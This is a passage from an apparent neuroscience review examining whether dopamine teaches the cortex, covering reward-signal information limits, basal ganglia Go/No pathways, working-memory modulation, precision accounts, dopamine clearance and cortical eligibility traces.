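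A dopamine signal that is the same everywhere falls far short of that. Suppose it takes a new value ten times a second and neurons can distinguish eight levels of it. Eight levels amount to 3 bits, so the signal carries at most 30 bits a second. Over 10⁹ seconds that is 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 3,300 synapses. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. If each carried only one bit a second, vision would supply 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over the same period, or 20 bits for every synapse. The figure for vision overstates what there is to learn, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive, but the figure for dopamine is also an upper limit, and it is more than 60,000 times smaller.

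Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, drew the same contrast for machines in 2016. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He estimated that a machine gets a few bits of information from rewards once in a while, but can get millions of bits per example by predicting missing parts of its input.

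Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung calculated in 2005 how much this slows learning in a simple network with one layer of connections. They compared three methods. The first gives every output unit its own error. The second adds a little random noise to each output unit and changes the weights according to whether the overall error goes up or down. The third adds the noise to every individual connection instead. With each method running at its best speed, the second was slower than the first by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and the third was slower than the second by a factor equal to the number of inputs. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the second method is therefore 100 times slower than the first, and the third is 100,000 times slower than the first. The noisy methods are slower because all the noise affects the same overall error, which makes each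 unit's contribution hard to pick out.

Together, these arguments make it very unlikely that a uniform reward signal taught the cortex most of what it knows. They leave open several smaller roles for dopamine. Reward might only adjust representations that prediction has already built, which takes far less information than building them from nothing. These adjustments might happen only in certain areas. Dopamine might also raise the learning rate for predictions at important moments, while the prediction errors determine what is learned.

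The arithmetic also leaves out the information already present at each synapse. Eligibility traces, feedback from the chosen action and random feedback all let one broadcast number change different synapses differently, so schemes that use them need not be as slow as pure trial and error with noise. How they would perform in a network the size of a real cortex is unknown, but Werfel and colleagues' result suggests that problems would appear at that size.

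The argument counts less against dopamine as a teacher of the striatum, even though the striatum also has a great many synapses. Part of the striatum's job is to estimate value, which is a single number. The error in that estimate is also a single number, so the dopamine signal carries all of it. The weight transport problem affects only the synapses further back, in the cortex.

### Where reward might mislead, and where it may be needed

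Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain learns, raises a different objection. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* ("RL" is reinforcement learning), he argues that training perception with reward would lead to wishful thinking. If seeing a good school report is rewarding, a visual system that learned to maximize reward would end up seeing top grades on every report. Predictive learning avoids this problem because the next input contradicts a false perception.

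A reader objected that DeepMind's game-playing networks learned to interpret the screen from the score alone, yet did not hallucinate high scores. Byrnes replied that the score came from the game, so the network's interpretation could not change it. A person's reward often does depend on interpretation, since the brainstem cannot process the words in a school report and relies on the cortex to signal that the news is good.

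His reply is convincing for a cortex that learns whatever brings the most reward, but less convincing against the models of Hennig and colleagues and of Tsurumi and colleagues, which use the dopamine error to make reward predictions more accurate. Representing good grades that are not there doesn't help a network trained that way, because it will then predict a reward that doesn't come.

Byrnes later specified that his claim was about low-level sensory processing and ruled out only a direct role for reward. Reward can still affect perception through attention. Someone who loves finding coins on the pavement will look hard at anything small and shiny, and their visual cortex may learn more about those objects as a result, even if it is only learning to predict.

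Byrnes gives a different account of the areas that make decisions. If someone jumps for a branch and it breaks, the areas that predict should learn what happened, so that the person expects it next time, while the areas that make decisions should become less likely to produce the same plan. Byrnes has suggested that the decision-making areas might learn sequences in the ordinary way, but only when dopamine signals that things are going better than expected. If dopamine were constant, these areas would learn bad plans as readily as good ones. By the definitions used earlier, dopamine would be doing some teaching here, which puts Byrnes close to the first view on the frontal cortex.

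Byrnes originally distinguished the frontal lobe, which receives signals from the basal ganglia, from the rest of the cortex, which he thought did not. He then learned that the inferotemporal cortex, which recognizes objects, is an exception with a complete loop of its own. Recognition should not depend on what would be pleasant to see, so he proposed that this loop helps to choose which object to attend to. He has since withdrawn much of the anatomy in his 2021 account of dopamine, including his diagrams of the loop, and he warns readers not to assume that he still believes everything he wrote about sensory processing. He stands by his general arguments about which kinds of learning need which signals.

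O'Reilly's *This is how the Neocortex Learns* also describes a second, faster kind of learning in the layer 5 neurons that carry the cortex's output. It uses eligibility traces that last for seconds, and it lets behaviour draw quickly on representations that prediction has built slowly. O'Reilly thinks that signals from the thalamus probably drive this learning, but he acknowledges that dopamine can drive learning through eligibility traces in the cortex as well as in the basal ganglia. So neither he nor Byrnes holds the second view in its purest form, but both claim that most learning in the cortex is predictive and that reward affects thought and action mainly through the loop.

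### How the loop turns values into choices

If dopamine trains only the striatum, the striatum needs some way to influence what the cortex does. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of O'Reilly's online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the circuit. Nearly all the main neurons in the basal ganglia inhibit the neurons they connect to, so the circuit works largely by applying and removing inhibition.

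1. A pattern of activity in the cortex represents a possible action or plan. Axons carry it to the striatum.
2. Two groups of striatal neurons respond. One begins the direct pathway, or "Go" pathway, and the other begins the indirect pathway, or "No" pathway. How strongly each responds depends on its synapses from the cortex.
3. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits the thalamus. The Go neurons inhibit the output nuclei and so release the thalamus. The No neurons inhibit an intermediate nucleus that normally restrains the output nuclei, which then fire more and hold the thalamus back.
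4. A released thalamus excites the cortex, and the plan's activity continues and can lead to movement. If the thalamus stays inhibited, the activity gets no such support, and another plan can replace it.

Releasing the thalamus lets an existing plan proceed but does not create one. The textbook compares it to a green light. The anatomy fits this comparison. In the rat, about 2.8 million striatal neurons on each side of the brain converge on roughly 30,000 output neurons. A channel this narrow can raise or lower activity the cortex is already producing, but it could hardly supply the detailed content of a plan.

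Dopamine trains the two pathways in opposite directions. A burst strengthens recently active synapses on Go neurons, which have D1 receptors, and weakens them on No neurons, which have D2 receptors. A dip does the reverse. The striatum clears dopamine faster than any other part of the brain, which lets its neurons respond to brief changes in dopamine.

For example, a rat can go to a bush or to a stream. Its cortex has learned by prediction that the bush has berries and the stream has water, and both plans become active. Each plan's net support is its Go weight minus its No weight, which is 0.1 for the bush and 0.2 for the stream. The rat would normally go to the stream, but random variation in its neural activity sends it to the bush this time, and it finds berries. The reward is worth 1 and the rat had predicted 0.2, so the error is +0.8. The learning rate is 0.1 and the bush plan has an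 eligibility trace of 1, so the plan's Go weight rises by 0.08 and its No weight falls by 0.08. The stream plan has a trace of 0, so its weights stay the same.

| Plan | Go | No | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, throughout | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Bush, before the berries | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Bush, after the berries | 0.58 | 0.32 | +0.26 |
| Bush, after the berries, when the rat is full | 0.46 | 0.32 | +0.14 |

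After one reward, the rat prefers the bush. In the last row, a full stomach reduces the response of the Go neurons to food plans by a fifth, and the stream wins even though every synapse is as strong as before. When the rat is hungry again, the bush wins. The cortex predicts berries at the bush and water at the stream whether or not the rat is hungry, so hunger changes the rat's choice without changing these predictions. How hunger affects the calculation is an open question. Morita and Kumar used background dopamine in a channel for food, while Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can overrule the values that the striatum has learned.

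The example simplifies the competition. In real animals, Go and No neurons for the same action are usually active together. The Computational Cognitive Neuroscience chapter favours a graded account, in which the balance between them sets how strongly each action proceeds and the final selection happens further downstream. The basal ganglia also send signals directly to movement centres in the brainstem, and animals that have lost the whole cortex can still move well by this route. The lamprey, a jawless fish with very little cortex, has essentially the same basal ganglia as a monkey. It is easier to explain why the basal ganglia can learn from reward with hardly any cortex if the cortex came later and added knowledge of the world to a system that could already select actions.

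In O'Reilly's account, the loop releases and holds back activity, and signals from the basal ganglia could also train the cortex through the thalamus. Reward would then teach the cortex indirectly, even if no dopamine reached it.

### What a cortex with limited memory should learn

One weakness of the idea that the cortex predicts everything is that an animal's memory is limited and most of what it could predict is useless to it. A cortex that ignored reward might use up that memory learning how leaves move in the wind. This suggests that reward should at least influence what the cortex learns to predict.

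Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, tested when that would help. Their simulated learner starts at the root of a branching tree and chooses at each fork between two actions, each of which makes one branch more likely but not certain. In the simplest tree, the learner passes two forks and reaches one of four end points, where it may find a reward. It does this 400 times, and the reward moves after the first 200.

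The learner has two modules. The model-free module, which represents subcortical areas such as the striatum, learns from reward how good each action is at each fork. The model-based module, which represents the cortex, learns how likely each action is to lead to each branch and uses this to compute the best choice. It can track only a few of these links between actions and branches, often four of a possible twelve. If it tracks no links for an action, it uses the model-free value.

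Farrell and Toyoizumi compared two ways of using the limited memory. MaxReward keeps the links that have led to reward. MaxReach keeps the links nearest the root, regardless of reward. These links help in reaching any part of the tree.

The result depended on the tree. In one version, each action at the first choice led to its usual branch 70 per cent of the time, while each action at the second always had the same result. MaxReach did as well as MaxReward while the reward stayed put, because MaxReward gained nothing by storing links that never vary. When the reward moved to the other side of the tree, MaxReach did better because it had already stored the links leading there. In another version, both choices were uncertain. MaxReward did better as long as the reward stayed in place. After the reward moved, MaxReach was ahead for about 25 attempts before MaxReward overtook it. The same pattern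 appeared in larger trees whenever memory was short. With room for six links or more in the small tree, the two strategies performed equally well.

General knowledge is therefore more useful than knowledge selected by reward when rewards move often, and less useful when they stay in place. For most animals, food, water and danger move around, and the animal's needs change even when nothing else does. Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest that this may explain why the cortex gets so much less dopamine than the striatum. It could also help explain why the two are separate structures, since distance keeps the strong reward signals in the striatum from reaching the cortex.

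The simulation is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The model contains no neurons or dopamine, and it doesn't establish how often rewards move in nature. It also resets the model-free values to zero when the reward moves, so the learner doesn't have to notice the change or unlearn its old preference. Farrell and Toyoizumi present the two strategies as extremes and expect real animals to fall between them. They suggest that the cortex might briefly reserve memory for a newly rewarded task, then free it once subcortical learning has caught up.

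Even MaxReward differs considerably from a model in which dopamine trains the cortex. Reward determines which links MaxReward stores, but it learns the probability of each link by counting what happens, so reward acts as a filter on predictive learning. A cortex that worked like this would need dopamine, or some other reward signal, to mark what is worth learning about, but it would not need an error signal that specifies how its synapses should change.

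Farrell and Toyoizumi propose testing people on trees too large to memorize. After the reward moves, someone using MaxReach should improve quickly once they find its new location, especially at the first fork. Someone using MaxReward should take about as long to improve as they did the first time. In simulated data, the first choices made just after the move distinguished the two strategies, which agreed closely almost everywhere else.

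In another model, which Francesca Greenstreet, Jesse Geerts and colleagues published in February 2026, the cortex saves memory in a different way. It learns by self-supervised prediction to compress actions into a simple map, on which actions with similar results lie close together. The subcortical module then learns from reward which parts of the map are good. Farrell and Toyoizumi point out that recordings from the striatum also show related actions represented near each other. The model's subcortical module cannot work without the cortical one, but animals can sometimes carry out a well-practised skill after losing their motor cortex.

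## The view that dopamine adjusts cortical activity and does not teach

If dopamine trains only the striatum, the dopamine that reaches the cortex must do something else. According to the third view, it changes how cortical neurons respond while it is present but does not change their synapses. Most of the evidence comes from studies of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds after it disappears from view.

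In 1979, Patricia Goldman-Rakic and colleagues depleted dopamine in part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex. According to the review *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* (2021), this damaged working memory as badly as removing the tissue. The treatment also depleted noradrenaline, a related chemical, but Goldman-Rakic later impaired working memory with drugs that block D1 dopamine receptors.

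### Dopamine receptors in the cortex

Dopamine receptors are proteins on the surface of neurons and fall into two families. D1 receptors raise the level of a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP inside the neuron, and D2 receptors lower it. Activating either type changes how strongly the neuron responds to its other inputs but does not make it fire on its own.

Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021), in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, measured both the D1 and D2 families of dopamine receptors in macaques. D1 receptors were between a sixth and a third as dense in areas of the cortex as in the caudate, a part of the striatum. The caudate had plenty of D2 receptors, but the cortex had too few for the method to detect. Research on dopamine in the primate cortex has therefore concentrated on D1.

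D1 stimulation helps only up to a point. In *Inverted-U dopamine D1 receptor actions on prefrontal neurons engaged in working memory*, Vijayraghavan, Wang and colleagues (2007) recorded from single neurons while monkeys remembered the position of a spot on a screen. Each neuron fired most when the monkey was remembering one particular position. The experimenters then released a D1-activating drug right beside the neuron. A low dose reduced firing for the other positions, which made the neuron more selective. A high dose reduced firing for every position, and the selectivity disappeared.

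For example, a neuron might fire 20 times a second for its preferred direction and 10 times for the opposite one. If a low dose changes these rates to 19 and 4, the difference grows from 10 to 15. If a high dose changes them to 4 and 3, the difference is only 1.

Performance follows the same pattern. Blocking prefrontal D1 receptors impairs working memory, and so does stimulating them too much, as the review *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* (2022) describes. A graph of performance against D1 stimulation is therefore shaped like an upside-down U. Ageing can leave an animal with too little D1 stimulation, and stress can cause too much.

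An effect that is best at a middle level is more consistent with dopamine adjusting activity than with dopamine carrying a prediction error, because a larger error should produce a larger synaptic change. The monkeys also already knew the task, and the drug changed how their neurons fired while they performed it.

However, the curve does not fit everything that prefrontal dopamine affects. Floresco (2013), in *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility*, reports that switching between rules depends on D1 and D2 receptors together, and that overstimulating them does not seem to impair switching.

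### Keeping information and replacing it

Daniel Durstewitz and Jeremy Seamans proposed how dopamine could protect a memory. In their models, a group of neurons holds an item in memory by exciting one another, so they keep firing after the item has gone. The network's possible states are like a landscape with hollows. Activity settles into one hollow, and a distraction has to push it over the rim to replace the memory. Stimulating D1 dopamine receptors makes the hollows deeper and wider and reduces background firing, so the memory survives larger disturbances.

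According to their dual-state theory, D2 receptors have the opposite effect. When they dominate, the hollows are shallow and the network moves easily between items, which helps when the situation changes but leaves memories open to distraction. *Brain network dynamics during working memory are modulated by dopamine* (2021) reports that dopamine affects both the stability of activity across the human brain and the switching between states, as the theory predicts. But whole-brain activity cannot show which of these effects begin in the cortex, and the D2 half of the theory is less certain for the cortex because D2 receptors are scarce in the monkey cortex.

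In other theories, the striatum is responsible for replacing memories. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* (2025) describes a common version, in which cortical dopamine keeps memories stable and striatal dopamine helps to update them through the basal ganglia. In this view, the striatum works like a gate, letting some information into working memory and keeping the rest out. An animal could learn what to remember by training this gate, while dopamine in the cortex only helped to hold the information it let in.

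### Strengthening a signal against the background

Dopamine may also make some inputs stand out. Vander Weele, Siciliano and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine enhances signal-to-noise ratio in cortical-brainstem encoding of aversive stimuli*, studied prefrontal neurons that send axons to the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region involved in defensive behaviour. They recorded from 32 of these neurons in mice while stimulating the dopamine axons in the prefrontal cortex. The stimulation increased the neurons' response to an unpleasant puff of air, but did not change their resting activity, their response to sugar, or the responses of 99 other, unidentified neurons.

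These neurons have few dopamine receptors, and in slices of brain tissue the same stimulation did not make them more excitable. Vander Weele and colleagues therefore suggest that dopamine acts on their sensory input. In the same slices, dopamine reduced the firing of neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, and a D2 blocker prevented this. So D2 receptors do have a measurable effect in the rodent cortex.

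They also tested whether cortical dopamine teaches preferences. Rats that received the stimulation in one part of a chamber neither sought out that part nor avoided it. In another test, rats had learned that one cue meant sugar and another meant a shock. When both cues came on together, stimulated rats spent less time at the sugar port and more time frozen than control rats did. Dopamine had shifted the rats' behavior toward one of two responses they had already learned. *Functional diversity of dopamine axons in prefrontal cortex during classical conditioning* (2024) cites two other studies in which such stimulation neither reinforced nor suppressed actions, and one with conflicting results.

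The lack of a place preference is good evidence that cortical dopamine does not reinforce actions the way stimulating the whole VTA does. It is weaker evidence against the models of Tsurumi and colleagues, in which cortical dopamine trains representations and the striatum learns their value, because a representation can change without making the animal return to the place where the change happened.

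### Working memory across the whole cortex

Dopamine in one cortical area can affect activity in another. The review *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* describes how Noudoost and Moore manipulated D1 receptors in the frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze, while monkeys simply looked at a fixed point. The manipulation changed how neurons in V4, a visual area, responded to images.

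Froudist-Walsh and colleagues modelled such effects on a larger scale. They mapped D1 receptors in 109 areas and found that the number of receptors per neuron rises from the early sensory areas to the parietal and frontal cortex. They then built a model of 40 areas, connected as in the real brain, and used it to simulate remembering a target while ignoring a distractor. With a moderate level of dopamine, the target triggered lasting activity across the frontal and parietal areas, and the distractor did not displace it. With too little or too much dopamine, the target caused only a brief response.

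Even then, the model's memory was not completely lost. Recent activity left some synapses stronger for a short time, and a neutral stimulus could later bring back a memory, but always of the most recent item, which was the distractor.

Dopamine protected the model from the distractor by weakening the inhibition of the main neurons' cell bodies and strengthening the inhibition of their dendrites, the branches that receive input from other areas. When Froudist-Walsh and colleagues removed this change in inhibition but kept dopamine's other effects, the model became distractible.

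The areas with lasting activity matched published recordings in 18 of 19 cases. This supports the model's wiring more than its map of receptors, because shuffling the connections significantly changed the match, but shuffling the D1 densities between areas did not. A later review, *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (2024), adds that many receptor measurements do not distinguish between cell types, and the model's explanation depends on those types.

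In a further version, the model had to learn which of two cues to remember. Rewards strengthened the connections from the active cortical neurons to the VTA, and mistakes weakened them. By the seventh trial, dopamine arrived with the right cue and the model remembered it. When the rule changed, the model took a few trials to adjust. All the lasting changes were in the connections to the VTA, so the model learned from reward what to remember without dopamine training any synapses between cortical neurons.

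### Dopamine as confidence

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a more general proposal, in which dopamine signals precision. In statistics, precision is the inverse of variance, so a precise estimate is one that deserves confidence. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) suggested that dopamine might encode the precision of errors in predicting sensory input. Later versions apply the idea mainly to plans. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, use a rule of this form:

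probability of choosing a plan ∝ e^(precision × value of the plan)

The value measures how closely the expected outcome matches the outcomes the agent prefers. If one plan has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, precision has the following effect:

| Precision | Chance of choosing the better plan |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98% |

The values are the same in every row. An agent with low precision still assigns the better plan a higher value, but that difference hardly affects its choice. A reward prediction error, by contrast, changes the values themselves.

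A confidence signal and a reward prediction error can look alike in a recording. An unexpected reward raises confidence that things are going well, and a missing reward lowers it. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, confidence rises at the cue and the reward adds little. Simulations by FitzGerald and colleagues reproduced the burst at the cue and the dip after an omitted reward, even though the simulated agent did not learn from reward prediction errors.

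Friston and Parr (2026) point out in *The phantastic organ* that the accounts make different predictions. If dopamine tracks confidence in a plan, it should also respond to information that helps an animal choose, even when that information brings no reward. They also note that dopamine medication improves movement in Parkinson's disease before the patient could have learned anything. The medication could produce this immediate effect by changing how striatal neurons respond, so the improvement doesn't establish what dopamine does in the cortex.

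FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that their precision model does not explain why silencing dopamine neurons can teach an animal to avoid something. A negative prediction error would explain it. Friston and Parr also connect precision with the learning rate, since a brain should revise its beliefs more when it trusts the error more. Dopamine would then be permissive, in the sense defined earlier, and would matter more to learning than the purest form of the third view allows.

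### When modulation looks like teaching

If dopamine changes brain activity, it also changes what the brain learns, even if it has no place in the learning rule. In self-supervised prediction, a connection changes more when the sending unit is more active. Imagined as a simple case, a cue comes on and a sound follows two seconds later. With normal dopamine, the unit that represents the cue is still active at 0.8 when the sound arrives. Without dopamine, its activity has faded to 0.1. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the error is 1, the connection strengthens by 0.08 with dopamine and 0.01 without it. An experimenter who blocked dopamine would therefore see much less learning, even though the learning rule had not changed.

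Poor performance can also be mistaken for a failure to learn. In another simulation, FitzGerald and colleagues held precision at 0.1 for 32 trials to imitate a loss of dopamine. The agent performed as if it had learned nothing, but it was still learning from how often each outcome followed each choice. Once precision returned to normal, it did about as well as an agent whose precision had never been lowered.

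They then imitated stimulation by setting precision to 16 whenever the agent chose an option that was never rewarded. In their model, high confidence biases perception towards good outcomes, so the agent inferred that it had been rewarded and learned accordingly. It came to prefer this option to one that was rewarded half the time. Learning that follows the dopamine signal therefore does not prove that dopamine teaches, because the signal may have changed what the brain perceived.

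To separate the two views, an experiment has to keep cortical activity the same during the event and vary only the dopamine that follows, while the eligibility trace lasts. Testing should wait until dopamine is back to normal. If dopamine teaches, the recently active synapses will have changed, and reversing the dopamine signal will reverse the change. If dopamine only adjusts activity, the earlier signal will make no difference. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest another test, based on their prediction that dopamine cannot change a synapse unless the receiving neuron is active. But the three-factor rule also needs activity to create a trace, so this test separates the views only if the activity has ended before dopamine arrives.

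Iwashita (2014), in *Phasic activation of ventral tegmental neurons increases response and pattern similarity*, showed awake mice an image and stimulated their VTA. The stimulation raised activity in prefrontal neurons for about 30 seconds, through D1 receptors, but the neurons came to respond more strongly to the image only if it had appeared half a second before the stimulation. If dopamine merely amplified current activity, the response to an image shown during those 30 seconds should have grown too. The result seems better explained by an eligibility trace, although the stimulation also reached other parts of the brain, and activity from the image may have continued into the stimulation.

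Dopamine could both adjust cortical activity and teach. FitzGerald and colleagues say that their model does not rule out a three-factor rule, and some researchers have reported lasting, dopamine-dependent changes at cortical synapses. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) proposes that background dopamine sets how heavily the cortex weighs its stored expectations, and that dopamine also has a permissive role in learning, controlling how long synapses stay open to change. A prefrontal neuron could learn from a brief burst of dopamine and then depend on background dopamine to keep what it learned in working memory.

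## How much dopamine reaches the cortex, how fast, and what it signals

The three views imply different requirements for dopamine in the cortex. If dopamine teaches the cortex directly, the signal has to be strong enough, arrive in time and follow the error. If it only adjusts how cortical neurons fire, it can arrive more slowly and carry little information about any single event. If it trains only the striatum, the cortex could still learn with very little dopamine of its own.

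### The amount

Pictures of dopamine axons in the cortex can make them look more plentiful than they are, because researchers usually brighten the image until the axons stand out. Zhou (2025), in *Whole-Brain Confocal Imaging Provides an Accurate Global View of the Nigral Dopamine System*, avoided this by photographing a whole slice of mouse brain under a single setting. A red stain marked tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme neurons need to make dopamine. The striatum was intensely red, and the cortex just above it showed almost no red.

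The images support a large difference, but Zhou did not count axons to measure it. The slice included the motor and somatosensory cortex, but Zhou does not mention the medial prefrontal cortex, which has one of the densest dopamine supplies in rodents. The stain also marks axons that release noradrenaline, because noradrenaline neurons make dopamine first and then convert it. If some of the faint red in the cortex comes from these axons, the dopamine axons there are even sparser than they look, which strengthens Zhou's case.

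Zhou cites four earlier papers for chemical measurements that put the dopamine content of the striatum at about 70 times that of the frontal cortex in rodents and humans. The two rodent papers tested treatments, one with methamphetamine and the other with progesterone soon after birth. The two human papers used postmortem brains. Hall, Sedvall and Magnusson (1994), in *Distribution of D1- and D2-Dopamine Receptors, and Dopamine and Its Metabolites*, found dopamine mainly in the basal ganglia. Musshoff (1999), in *A systematic regional study of dopamine and dopamine-derived salsolinol and norsalsolinol levels*, compared 15 regions in 32 brains and found the most dopamine in the striatum, followed by the substantia nigra and the hypothalamus. The papers all show far more dopamine in the striatum, but the figure of 70 is rough because it pools different species and kinds of study. The ratio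 for any particular cortical area could be well above or below 70.

Tissue content also differs from the amount that acts on neurons, because most of the dopamine in a tissue sample was stored inside axons and only released dopamine can reach a receptor.

### Where the axons go

The ratio doesn't show the large differences between cortical areas and between species. Berger, Gaspar and Verney drew attention to the species differences in 1991. In rats, dopamine axons run mostly to the frontal cortex and a few other regions, and many end in the deep layers. In monkeys and humans, they reach the whole cortex, and many also end in the outermost layer. An experiment in the mouse visual cortex, for example, may therefore underestimate what dopamine could do in the human visual cortex.

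According to the anatomical work that Alm (2021) reviews in *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*, the densest supply of dopamine axons in the human cortex goes to the motor areas and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The prefrontal areas receive less, and Alm calls the belief that they receive most of the axons a widespread misconception. Yet most research on cortical dopamine concerns the prefrontal cortex, as does the best-known model of the direct view, by Wang and colleagues. If density were the best guide to where dopamine teaches, the motor cortex would be a better place to look in humans.

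A single dopamine neuron spreads widely in the striatum. Matsuda and colleagues (2009) traced individual neurons in rats and found that each had nearly half a metre of axon there on average, enough to cover almost 3 per cent of the striatum's volume. If the same neurons also sent branches to the cortex, the two structures would receive much the same signal. But *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (Foo, Lozada and colleagues, 2021) cites tracing work in mice in which VTA neurons with axons in the somatosensory cortex had no branches in the striatum. These neurons could therefore send the cortex a different signal, so a prediction error recorded in the striatum is not firm evidence that they carry one too.

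Some of the dopamine in the cortex may come from noradrenaline neurons in the brainstem, which can release some of the dopamine they make before converting it to noradrenaline. In 2001, Paola Devoto and colleagues reported that the level of dopamine outside cells in the rat parietal and occipital cortex, which have few dopamine axons, was only modestly lower than in the medial prefrontal cortex. They proposed that noradrenaline axons, which run throughout the cortex, release the additional dopamine. If so, counts of dopamine axons underestimate how much dopamine the cortex gets. But this would do little to support the view that dopamine teaches the cortex directly. Noradrenaline neurons respond strongly to arousing and surprising events, and the dopamine they release would presumably follow those events instead of the reward prediction error of the midbrain.

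### Why a small supply can still matter

Dopamine acts through receptors, and the difference between the cortex and the striatum is smaller for D1 receptors than for dopamine itself. Froudist-Walsh and colleagues found that D1 receptors in macaque cortex were between a sixth and a third as dense as in the caudate. If the 70 to 1 ratio for dopamine also held for those areas, the cortex would still have roughly 12 to 23 times less dopamine per D1 receptor than the striatum. In humans, Hall and colleagues found that D1 receptors were four to seven times as dense as D2 receptors in several cortical and limbic regions, so a comparison based on D2 receptors would make the cortex look much less sensitive to dopamine than it is.

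Dopamine could also influence the thalamus through neurons in a thin band at the very bottom of the cortex, even if it reached little else in the cortex. *Structure and function of neocortical layer 6b* (Feldmeyer, 2023) describes neurons in this band that express the gene for the D1 receptor and send axons to parts of the thalamus that exchange signals with the cortex. In mice, the band is often only about 50 micrometres thick.

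A weak teaching signal can still work if it acts often enough. In Wang and colleagues' model, dopamine changed the weights in tiny steps over thousands of problems.

Some experiments have found that dopamine excites the main cortical neurons, and others that it inhibits them. Zhou suggests that the true effect may be too small to detect reliably. That is possible, but a strong effect could also produce conflicting results if dopamine excited some neurons and inhibited others, or had opposite effects at low and high doses. The dose mattered in the monkey experiments of Vijayraghavan and colleagues, so two laboratories using different doses could easily have reported different results.

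The cortex's low dopamine content is better evidence against the claim that the cortex learns everything from dopamine than against the claim that it learns some things from it. How much the low content weakens the case for direct teaching depends on how long dopamine stays in the cortex and what it signals.

### How long dopamine stays

In the striatum, proteins called dopamine transporters quickly pump released dopamine back into the axons. The cortex has few of them, so dopamine lingers there, as Alm explains. Ciliax, Drash and colleagues did find the transporter in the mesocortical pathway (*Immunocytochemical localization of the dopamine transporter in human brain*). In the cortex, the noradrenaline transporter takes up much of the remaining dopamine, and enzymes break down some of the rest.

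Slow removal partly makes up for the small supply of dopamine, because a molecule that no transporter captures can drift further from the axon that released it and reach more receptors. But this also makes the signal less precise in space and time.

The speed of removal can have a large effect on timing. Suppose an unexpected drop of juice raises a mouse's dopamine 1 unit above its background level, and a second event follows 3 seconds later. To use two illustrative rates, if the extra dopamine halves every 0.5 seconds, only about 0.02 units are left by the second event, but if it halves every 3 seconds, 0.5 units are left.

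| Second event | Correct error | Dopamine with fast removal | Dopamine with slow removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, unexpected drop | +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.70 |
| A drop the mouse fully expected | 0 | +0.02 | +0.50 |
| A small, expected drop that never comes | −0.2 | −0.18 | +0.30 |

With fast removal, the dopamine level stays close to the correct error. With slow removal, the small drop looks more than three times as good as it was. The result in the last row is worse, because the dopamine neurons pause correctly but dopamine left over from the first drop hides the pause. A synapse that was active just before the disappointment should weaken, but under the three-factor rule it would strengthen.

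The direct view could still hold if synapses respond to changes in dopamine and ignore its level. The changes at the second event are the correct +0.2, 0 and −0.2 at either speed. Synapses could use them as the error signal if the machinery inside cortical neurons can detect such changes against a raised background.

Some dopamine changes measured in the cortex last far longer than those in the example. Alm describes an experiment in which a food pellet or a move to a new environment raised dopamine in the frontal cortex of rats by about 50 per cent for 30 to 40 minutes. The experimenters proposed that the level reflects arousal, which can come from reward or stress. A rise that long cannot indicate which second of the past half-hour should change a synapse, but there could be shorter signals on top of it.

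### How long synapses wait

A slow dopamine signal can change a synapse only if it arrives while the eligibility trace lasts. This trace is the mark that makes a recently active synapse ready to change. The clearest measurements of this timing for dopamine come from the striatum. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014), Yagishita and colleagues used light to release glutamate, the transmitter that cortical axons use, onto single spines in striatal tissue. They also used light to trigger dopamine release at different times. Dopamine made the spines grow only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate input began.

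*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews the experiment in more detail. In each trial, the experimenters paired glutamate with spikes in the receiving neuron ten times over about a second, and stimulated the dopamine axons for 0.3 seconds. After 15 trials, the spines had grown most if dopamine started during the pairing. They still grew if it started one second after the pairing ended, but not if it came two seconds too early or four seconds too late. Larger spines had stronger synapses, so this is good evidence for a three-factor rule in the striatum with a trace lasting about a second.

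Cortical synapses have traces too, and they last longer. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, demonstrated them in slices of mouse visual and prefrontal cortex. The main experiment went as follows:

1. They stimulated two sets of axons running to the same neuron. One set fired 10 milliseconds before the neuron's own burst of spikes, and the other fired 10 milliseconds after it.
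2. They repeated this 200 times, which took 20 seconds. On its own, it left both sets of synapses unchanged.
3. Straight afterwards, they released a chemical beside the neuron for 10 seconds.
4. They then checked whether the synapses had become stronger or weaker.

In both areas, noradrenaline strengthened the synapses that had fired before the neuron, and serotonin weakened those that had fired after it. Neither chemical had a lasting effect on synapses in visual cortex that had not gone through the pairing. The pairing therefore left an invisible mark on the synapses, which the chemicals turned into a lasting change. Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022), in *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, later reported that noradrenaline strengthens the visual cortex's responses and serotonin weakens them in this way.

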